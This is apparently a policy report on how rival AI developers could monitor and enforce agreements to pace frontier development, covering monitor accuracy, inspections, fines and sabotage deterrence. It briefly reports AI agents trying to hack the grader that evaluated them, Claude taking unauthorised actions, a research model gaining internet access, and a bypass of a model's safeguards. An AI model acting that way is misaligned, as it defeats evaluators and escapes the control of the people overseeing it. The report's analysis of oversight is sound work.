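An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability that the developer broke the rules that day from 0.01% to 8%. That justifies a closer look but not ending the agreement. A second check can resolve most of the doubt, but it helps much less when it repeats the first one's mistakes, for instance because both rely on the same misleading log (last row of the table).

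The example also assumes a very accurate monitor. If a developer runs 10,000 jobs a day, one false alarm in 1,000 days means one mistake in 10 million jobs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one job in 10,000 would raise about one false alarm per developer every day. Human reviewers could then fall behind, like the regulators who received too many flags from an oversensitive detector.

Someone must also be willing to start the second check. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any other, and Scher notes that none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute such reluctance partly to violators having powerful allies. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. With the example's figures, this would lead to about two needless inspections a year among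 six developers. Each would have to finish within the response window and would give outsiders another look inside a company.

### Would rivals accept the same monitor?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have helped tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they might also have spied. The treaty that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to introduce an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to be sure its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. If no level of access is both informative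 enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they cannot reach an agreement.

Some technologies are harder to monitor than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley puts AI data centres somewhere in between. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Checking the size of a training run could reveal how quickly a country can assemble compute and how a developer organises its most valuable work.

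Cheaper inspectors would not solve the problem of leaked secrets. In Gan's example, each country would pay for enough monitoring at the start of a pause as long as one unit cost it less than about 47 on his scale, and he assumed a cost of 27. Even if AI made inspectors free, the agreement would still fail if the country valued the secrets it lost at more than 47 per unit of monitoring. If AI also reduced leaks, both savings would lower the cost of each unit.

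Daley argues that AI makes monitors better at spying as well as at checking compliance. A series of compliance reports on a developer may reveal how often it runs experiments and, combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and publications, when its next model is due. The developer also has to consider what a future AI could extract from data it hands over today, so it may provide less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use this doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the developer more worried about spying.

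His remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the finding on compliance from all other information and lets the developer check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would serve this purpose. Both sides would inspect the building, machines and code, the developer would send its records in, and only the agreed result would come out. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but this does not show that a whole monitoring system could resist a state. An agreement also cannot control what a rival's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

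Rivals must also agree on who builds the AI monitor. A developer's own model would leak little, because the secrets would stay inside the company, but its rivals would have no reason to trust the model. They would trust a model they had built themselves, but then the developer would have to let a competitor's AI read its research. A third party's model might suit both sides if they could examine it thoroughly. But examining a model's weights is not yet a reliable way to predict how it will behave in every case, so they would have to rely on testing.

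A monitor may also share the faults of the models it watches, so input that confuses a model may confuse its monitor too. Adding more monitors built on the same model would not help. Amodei wrote that the AI agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them, so a monitor must also withstand attacks by the models it judges.

Monitoring with models from several developers would reduce shared mistakes, but more outsiders would then have software reading each company's secrets. The developers could plant test breaches to see how many the monitor catches. With 100 test breaches, they could measure a 90% detection rate to within about six percentage points. Such tests cover only the kinds of breach the testers have thought of. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what the tests must cover, and having independent teams repeat them, so that neither side can invent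 a new objection each time a deal comes close.

### Inspections now or better tools first

The commentary in AI Frontiers proposes to avoid most of these technical problems by letting inspectors see nearly everything. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier developers, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. The proposal needs no new technology, because companies already record most of this for their own purposes. It could cover rules that chip counts cannot, such as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

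Intrusive inspection has a good precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspectors only had to determine whether a truck carried a banned missile. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the rules for chemical inspections have stayed much the same since 1997.

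AI Frontiers acknowledges that inspection would expose trade secrets to rivals, but argues that rivals steal them anyway. Staff move between companies, researchers discuss discoveries openly at work, and even strong security may not keep out a determined state. If this is right, inspection reveals little that rivals would not learn anyway. The argument is more convincing for ideas that spread through gossip than for details of military work or a complete code base. An inspector with access to everything could learn the whole method, while a thief gets fragments and can't be sure they are current. A leak of the whole method to a country that was behind would also shorten the response window.

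Whole-lab inspection also covers only the developers that inspectors know about. To detect hidden projects, AI Frontiers relies on chip makers' records, with satellite pictures and electricity data as a further check. Those records can cover new chips well but would leave perhaps a million existing chips unaccounted for.

The two sides disagree less about the technology than about how much exposure governments will tolerate. Scher and Thiergart also think that access can often make up for missing technology, and that governments could verify many agreements soon if they wanted to badly enough. Daley doubts that the United States and China would accept the exposure, and argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. His objection is weaker for a pact among companies in one country, because a neutral inspector need not work for a foreign rival. The companies would still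 worry about commercial secrets, but they already let auditors see some of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the human counterpart of the AI inspector that sees secrets and reports a verdict. Amodei wanted them to check that a developer keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

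Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this kind of access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of its compute and training. Evaluators would see that material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

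The first large test of this arrangement came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It also noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh if they see only the conclusions.

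In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a pacing agreement used such a threshold, the developer and its inspector could see the same data and still disagree about whether there had been a breach. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in a developer's internal monitoring, as METR did when it tested Anthropic's.

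These evaluators are expensive. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, although that pays for building capacity and is not the price of monitoring one developer. Anthropic also said that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

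Before the team had started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, since METR itself says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic could also withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic's stated rule that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess does not cover friendships.

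The last of these criticisms matters most for rivals. They might accept METR's word about Anthropic's conduct today, but the company could send the evaluators away just before it broke an agreement. Rivals would be warned by the removal as long as they treated it as a warning. Amodei asked governments to require other frontier developers to admit evaluators too. Such a law could give evaluators a right to stay that no company could cancel on its own.

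## What penalties AI developers could impose on one another

Detection deters breaches only if the developer responsible loses something. In the models of a pause, the honest side can respond only by racing again. This punishes a late report as harshly as a secret training run, and it also endangers the side that resumes racing. With better monitoring, milder penalties could be enough.

Suppose a breach raises a developer's payoff from C to T, and the developer pays a fine F if the monitors catch it, which happens with probability q. The breach is worth T − qF on average, so it does not pay if

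F ≥ (T − C) / q.

In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, the gain T − C is 0.7.

| Chance that the monitors catch the breach | Smallest fine that deters it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 32% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 |

Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side. At 5% detection, the fine would have to be more than five times that, and nobody could collect it. At 50%, the required fine is slightly less than the 1.5 that each side loses when restraint breaks down into a race. The 32% row matches Gan's threshold, because a cheat caught in time drops from T to R, a loss of 2.2.

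The offender must also be able to pay the fine. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If a secret advance would add 10% to the value of a company that size, and the chance of detection is 50%, deterring it takes a fine of $193 billion. If skipping a safety test would earn the same company $200 million, a fine of $400 million is enough at the same chance of detection. A company could deposit the smaller sum in advance, but hardly the larger one.

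### Fines that keep developers out

Heavy fines deter cheating, but they also deter joining, because monitors sometimes accuse the innocent. Let f be the chance that an honest developer has to pay by mistake. Cheating now raises the chance of a fine only from f to q, so deterrence requires

F ≥ (T − C) / (q − f).

An honest member earns C − fF on average. If staying out is worth O, it joins only if

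F ≤ (C − O) / f.

Suppose that without an agreement both sides race, so O is 1. If the monitors catch 50% of breaches and wrongly fine 5% of honest developers, any fine between about 1.6 and 30 deters cheating and keeps honest developers in the agreement. If they catch only 10% and still wrongly fine 5%, the range narrows to between 14 and 30. If they catch 25% and wrongly fine 20%, the fine must be at least 14 to deter cheating but at most 7.5 to keep honest developers in, so no fine works.

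When there are several developers, one that stays out of the agreement still benefits from the others' caution. If that makes staying out worth 2, the largest fine developers would accept at a 5% error rate falls from 30 to 10, which is too small to deter breaches when monitors catch only 10% of them. Catching more breaches lowers the fine needed for deterrence without making membership less attractive. Reducing false accusations strengthens deterrence and also makes membership more attractive.

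Because most alarms may be false, the first response should be mild enough that it does almost no harm to an honest developer. Developers can hold back heavier penalties until after a second check.

### A ladder from questions to sabotage

The table sets out a possible ladder. The times are rough guesses, since AI developers have never used such a ladder on one another.

| Penalty | Who could impose it | How fast | Cost to the punisher |
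|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Any party, or the monitors | Hours | Almost none |
| Public notice | Any party, or evaluators free to publish | Days | Loss of credibility if the accusation is false |
| Closer inspection | Monitors with a right of access | Days to weeks | Inspectors' time |
| Loss of shared safety information | The developers that share it | Days | More danger from a rival that knows less about safety |
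| Forfeited deposit or contractual penalty | Whoever holds the money, or a court | Days for a deposit, months or years in court | Small, and the injured parties may gain |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Hours for cloud access, months for chips | Lost sales |
| Resumed racing | Any developer | Weeks | The dangers of a race |
| Sabotage of data centres | States | Hours, if prepared | Retaliation and possibly war |

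Developers could carry out the first four steps themselves, and they could always go back to racing, but the steps in between require outside help. A bank or neutral body would have to hold any deposit, and a court would have to rule if the offender disputed the forfeit. Gujarat's pollution regulator could deduct fines from deposits because it had legal power over the plants. Competitors who agreed to cut off a rival's chips might also need legal permission.

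Governments can already restrict chip sales quickly and quietly. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent private letters telling exporters they need a licence to ship chips or chip-making equipment to China. But cutting off deliveries does not affect chips a developer already owns. A developer that rents computing power could lose it the same day, while one with its own data centres could keep going for months.

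Withholding safety information is a poor penalty, even though it costs the punisher no money. The offender would still build powerful models but would know less about how to control them. Withholding something of commercial value, such as a shared research tool, would make more sense.

Existing groups that share AI resources offer few penalties to copy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Ostrom's principles to survey arrangements such as data cooperatives, public computing centres and open-source projects. It rates graduated sanctions among the least developed features, though the ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement. In federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, the only penalty is to exclude a member that misbehaves. Open-source communities have few penalties beyond social exclusion.

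Expulsion would be a weak threat in a pacing agreement, because an expelled developer would be free to race. By contrast, a farmer expelled from a *zanjera* could lose his land. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if members had something that outsiders could not get, such as chips or access to a market.

### Slowing a rival down

A penalty can fine a developer that cheats or slow it down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated race to study penalties and rewards that change developers' speed. Two developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A developer that pays for precautions advances one step a round. One that skips them advances faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

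If carelessness is 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the risk of disaster:

- **Above 78%:** developers learn to be careful without any penalties.
- **Between 33% and 78%:** everyone would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads.
- **Below 33%:** the extra speed is worth the risk, even for the group.

Copying the rival's last move does not help here, although it sustains cooperation in many repeated games. A developer that starts out careful and then copies a careless rival is already one step behind, so the rival wins the prize.

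Han and colleagues then let careful developers slow a careless rival by slowing themselves too. If each loses 0.75 steps a round, the risk above which careful play does better falls from 78% to about 67%, so careful play now does better in about a quarter of the middle range. If the penalty stops both developers completely, careful play does better throughout that range. A penalty can therefore work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender, but a mild one achieves much less.

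The results were similar when careless developers also risked losing a round's earnings, because those earnings were tiny compared with the prize. This suggests that fines would do little in a race for a dominant position, while losing compute might do a lot. But punishment is easier in the model than it would be in practice, because developers always see what their rival did in the previous round.

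When the risk is low, strong penalties stop developers from taking chances that would have benefited everyone. Han and colleagues therefore thought that when nobody knows how high the risk is, it is safer to reward careful developers, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them. But few developers in the model gave rewards, because a careful developer did better by leaving that to others. Elster's workers faced a similar problem with shunning people who refused to join the union.

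### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states already hold a harsher threat over one another. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. The rivals would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape its makers' control, since either could threaten their survival. To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

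Countries that fear a race too much to restart one could still use sabotage, which could stop the cheating without a race. Suppose sabotage returned both countries to where they were before the breach, with a payoff of 2.5 each, while a race would give each a payoff of 1. A country would then prefer sabotage to a race even if it saw a 50% chance that sabotage would lead to a war in which it lost everything. The threat is therefore believable, but a state might run an enormous risk to carry it out.

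*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat restrains only states that already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who does not. Progress in chips and training methods would also make the arrangement temporary. The paper accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats many practical questions as unsolved, including how a state could convince others that its strikes would hit only data centres and what de-escalation would look like.

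If the victim of covert sabotage mistakes it for an ordinary fault, the project slows down but its owner doesn't learn that cheating has consequences. Sabotage also conflicts with monitoring, because a complete register of data centres is a list of targets, and a state that fears an attack has a reason to leave some of them off.

The AI Futures Project suggests a related threat, "mutually assured compute destruction", for an international pause. During a long pause, countries could accumulate many chips that they are not using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could use those chips to advance suddenly and very fast.

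### The US government's action against Anthropic

In June 2026 a government abruptly penalised Anthropic, a frontier developer that had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defending computer systems. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary.

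On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from using two of its models without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

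Whether this was proportionate depends on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that much weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit one, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published no findings that outsiders could compare with it.

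Rasser proposes four levels of response:

1. For a narrow flaw, the developer fixes it and monitors the model.
2. If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the government sets conditions, narrows access and requires more logging.
3. If users can get round the safeguards on a high-risk capability, it restricts the model temporarily.
4. For an acute threat to national security, it issues an emergency order and starts a classified review.

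According to Anthropic, the flaw belonged at the first level, but the government went almost straight to the fourth. The public evidence therefore suggests that the response was disproportionate.

The government eased the controls more gradually than it had imposed them. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security.

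The penalty seems to have influenced other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened all other developers. But the action did not show them which rule to follow. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the June order could also look like retaliation. If other developers saw it that way, they learned to stay on good terms with the government.

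Its legal basis was also uncertain, and developers have less to fear from a penalty that a court may strike down. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described treating a chatbot's answer as a release of the technology behind it as a considerable stretch. A customer sued on 23 June.

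The episode differs from punishment under a pacing agreement because a state acted, no rival had agreed to any rule, and the complaint was about misuse rather than the speed of development. It does show how quickly a state can act against a company within its reach, and the danger of acting on one unconfirmed report, particularly from a competitor.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for flaws in safeguards. It scores how much capability a flaw gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. An agreement on pacing would need a similar scale for breaches, perhaps based on how much computing a breach involved, how long it lasted and whether the developer reported it.

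### Do breaches start small?

Small early penalties are useful only if breaches start small. Someone stealing irrigation water may begin with one field, but a country that has decided on a breakout has no reason to start with a minor offence, so the first thing its rivals discover may be a secret programme that is nearly finished.

An agreement that imposes routine duties, however, creates small offences, such as reporting an incident late, leaving some chips off a declaration or missing an inspection. A bill in the US Congress would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If a developer reported on the ninth day, a query and a small fine would be a reasonable response, and rivals would learn whether it corrects its mistakes.

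Small breaches can also expose a large one. A secret programme might need undeclared chips, false electricity records, a missing staff list, a refused inspection and an unreported test. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of noticing each of these five breaches, they have a 67% chance of noticing at least one, about twice the 32% required in Gan's single contest. With only two such breaches the chance is 36%, and with one it is 20%.

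This works better against a developer that drifts into cheating than against one that plans it. A careful cheat would file every report on time, admit inspectors to its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere, so late reports would mostly identify disorganised developers. The careful cheat would still find it hard to avoid using undeclared chips, unless the work needed very few.

The size of the penalty should depend on the seriousness of the breach as well as the number of earlier breaches, as Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions allows. Hiding 20,000 chips should bring a heavier penalty than filing a late report, even if both are first offences. Small fines also have to rise with repetition, or a rich developer may treat them as the price of ignoring the rule.

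Going through the steps one at a time would use up part of the response window. If a query, an inspection and a hearing took three months in all, the monitors in Gan's baseline would have nine months instead of 12 to find a programme at the start of the pause, so they would need to be a third more productive. The agreement would stop being supportable at about month 7 rather than month 18.9.

The parties could shorten the delay by acting first and investigating afterwards. The accused developer would shut down the suspect machines at once, and the shutdown order would lapse unless inspectors confirmed the breach by a deadline. Rasser suggests something similar for governments, with an emergency review in 72 hours, a temporary order, and a written decision within 30 days. An innocent developer would lose a few weeks' use of part of its compute, a much smaller loss than the end of the agreement.

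### Who would carry out the threat

A penalty deters only if developers expect someone to impose it. A threat to cut off a customer is as hard to believe as a threat to resume racing, because the supplier would lose sales while all the other developers would benefit.

Paying the forfeited deposit to the injured developers would give them a reason to punish breaches, but it would also tempt them to make unfounded accusations. Castellón's accusers kept a third of the fine, which did little harm when fines were a few pennies. The temptation would be much greater with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The money could instead go to safety research that all the developers could use. No rival would then have a special reason to press the case, so the agreement would have to make forfeiture automatic once the monitors confirmed a breach. That would also prevent the quiet forgiveness that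 ruined the scheme for nurses in Rajasthan, though developers might then put pressure on the monitors instead.

Governments can impose penalties that companies cannot, and heavy penalties can partly make up for weak monitoring. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the US government were willing to punish harshly, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to check how companies divide their compute. In the formula for fines, this means accepting a low q and raising F. However, a government may punish selectively. The AI Futures Project thinks this is easier under rules based on judgements of risk than under a fixed limit on compute, which applies equally to every company.

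The United States and China have no government above them to hold deposits or enforce contracts. The United States could threaten to cut off chips, but it already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which leaves it less to take away. It could instead offer to relax those restrictions while monitors confirmed that China was complying. China would then have something to lose by cheating, and the United States could respond by restoring the restrictions rather than by racing or attacking. The extra chips would also shorten the time China needed to overtake, so the offer would have to be small enough, or the monitoring good enough, to offset that advantage.

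## How far AI developers resemble users of a commons

Ostrom drew her eight design principles from villages that had developed their rules, guards and fines over generations. Frontier developers only began to discuss restraint seriously in 2026, so they are unlikely to have developed comparable arrangements by December. The principles still help distinguish the arrangements developers already have from those they would need to add.

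### The eight principles in December 2026

| Principle | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly met | Agreement on who is bound, and on how much progress is safe |
| Limits that suit local conditions | Absent | Any shared limit on pace |
| Users help to change the rules | Partly met | A say in government rules, and any part for Chinese developers |
| Accountable monitors | Partly met | Monitors who answer to rivals as well as to the company they watch |
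| Graduated sanctions | Absent | Any agreed penalty |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | Absent | Somebody to hear a complaint |
| Right to organise | Partly met | Legal protection for agreements about pace |
| Small groups within bigger ones | Partly met | A level that joins American and Chinese developers |

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so it is fairly clear who the developers are, but the signatories of their agreements are different groups. The White House accord of September includes the five best-known American developers and Nvidia, but no Chinese company. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration that France's President Macron promoted in November. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did companies that do not build frontier models, such as Synthesia,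 which makes AI video. Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China did not. Lists of the signatories also differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported a Canadian statement that named only six countries but ten companies, and left the Call open to more signatories.

Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may advance. Developers who signed in Paris promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to be able to shut down their own models even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord is voluntary. A company that signed both agreements has no numerical limit like the number of cows a farmer in Törbel could send up the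 mountain.

Developers have had some say in the rules because their executives negotiated directly with governments. They had much less say in the US government's framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the White House called them in for a briefing, and that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the details.

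METR's team inside Anthropic is the closest equivalent to Valencia's ditch-riders. In October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's internal monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

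That was a frank verdict from a monitor that relies on the company for access. But the ditch-riders worked for all the farmers on a canal, while no rival of Anthropic can appoint METR, dismiss it or ask it to look into something. In *Design principles for global commons*, the social scientist Paul Stern (2011) asked how well Ostrom's principles carry over to global resources and the risks of new technologies. He thought that monitors in those settings should instead be independent of the users, who have a reason to under-report, and should answer to everyone the resource affects. METR goes some way towards that by publishing its conclusions.

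The developers have agreed on no penalties, and the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Any pressure comes through reputation. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Staff can also punish a company by leaving. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both of gambling with people's lives (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Nobody controls how much bad publicity hurts a company, so it cannot be increased in steps.

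Developers also have no dedicated forum for settling disputes. A developer that thought a rival had broken the accord could complain in public or go to court. On sharing news of incidents, the Paris signatories recognised only the value of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

Developers therefore lack three principles altogether: suitable limits, graduated sanctions and cheap ways of settling disputes. In the review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, most commons that lacked any given one of these failed. Developers may lack them only because they started recently.

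### The right to organise

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed with competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Eleven days later the president invited the same companies to the White House, where they agreed to police themselves, according to the headline of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The executive branch encourages developers to organise, while their customers can sue under antitrust law to stop them.

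A safety pact can look much like a cartel, because both are agreements among competitors to hold back something buyers want. A village that limits felling also makes timber scarcer, but the villagers are the buyers. US antitrust law is mainly concerned with agreements, so a company takes little legal risk if it decides on its own to slow down, and more if it promises to slow down if its rivals do. Levi and Ostrom thought this kind of conditional promise sustained a commons.

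Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but it would give little legal protection to an agreement to limit the pace of development.

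Ostrom wanted governments to let users make their own rules, but Stern warns that this can backfire where users can shift the harm from their actions onto other people. This is a reason to keep any waiver narrow, because developers with broad permission to coordinate could agree to keep prices high as easily as to keep models safe. A neutral monitor that reported only a verdict would reduce this danger, since the companies would never see one another's plans.

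### The United States and China as a test of nesting

In a large irrigation system, the farmers on each canal police themselves, and a higher body deals with what they cannot settle. AI has company policies, national rules and international declarations, but they barely connect. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call, and China is in neither agreement. However, the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. Amodei praised this in November, though he also wants to keep American export controls on chips.

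In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir doubted that either government would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that the other was honouring it. He suggested starting with restraints that each side would want regardless of what the other did, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a line open in a crisis. A limit on the pace of AI is different, because a side that kept to it alone would fall behind. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic's call for a pause in June also required well-resourced developers in several countries to act together under the same terms.

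Nested governance can also fail within a country. Officials in a Chinese city with a successful AI company would have reasons to protect it, much as local officials had reasons to under-report air pollution. An international agreement would need monitors who were independent of local officials.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, always by their own decision. Heath (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". Axios reported that Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing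 frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay, which Amodei disclosed at the end of November, did not follow an incident. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

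None of these pauses depended on what a rival did, so they are evidence of caution rather than of mutual restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The pauses do suggest that developers can tolerate a short delay. Anthropic accepted one of six weeks, even though Amodei called that very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

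One company's restraint may achieve little by itself. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the delay it examined would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One reason the effect can be so small is that competitors may be close behind. Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability in months 10, 10.5 and 11. If only the leader waits six weeks, the second developer still gets there in month 10.5, so the capability arrives just two weeks later than it otherwise would. If all three wait six weeks, it arrives six weeks later.

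Outsiders also have trouble telling a real pause from a convenient one. Commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an insider would expose such a trick. Chip counts would not settle the matter, because the chips may be equally busy in both cases, but an evaluator who can see what each job is for could settle it.

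### What developers use up

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that lessons from small commons apply to international ones because the problems and underlying incentives are similar. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. For AI, those conditions include staff being free to report problems inside their own companies. Stern agreed that most of the principles carry over but listed ways global commons are harder to govern. The table compares AI developers with his two types of commons. The judgements about developers in the last column are this report's, not Stern's.

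| | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions | About ten |
| Awareness of the damage | Taking from the resource is the purpose of the work | Damage is an unintended by-product | A by-product, but executives discuss it openly |
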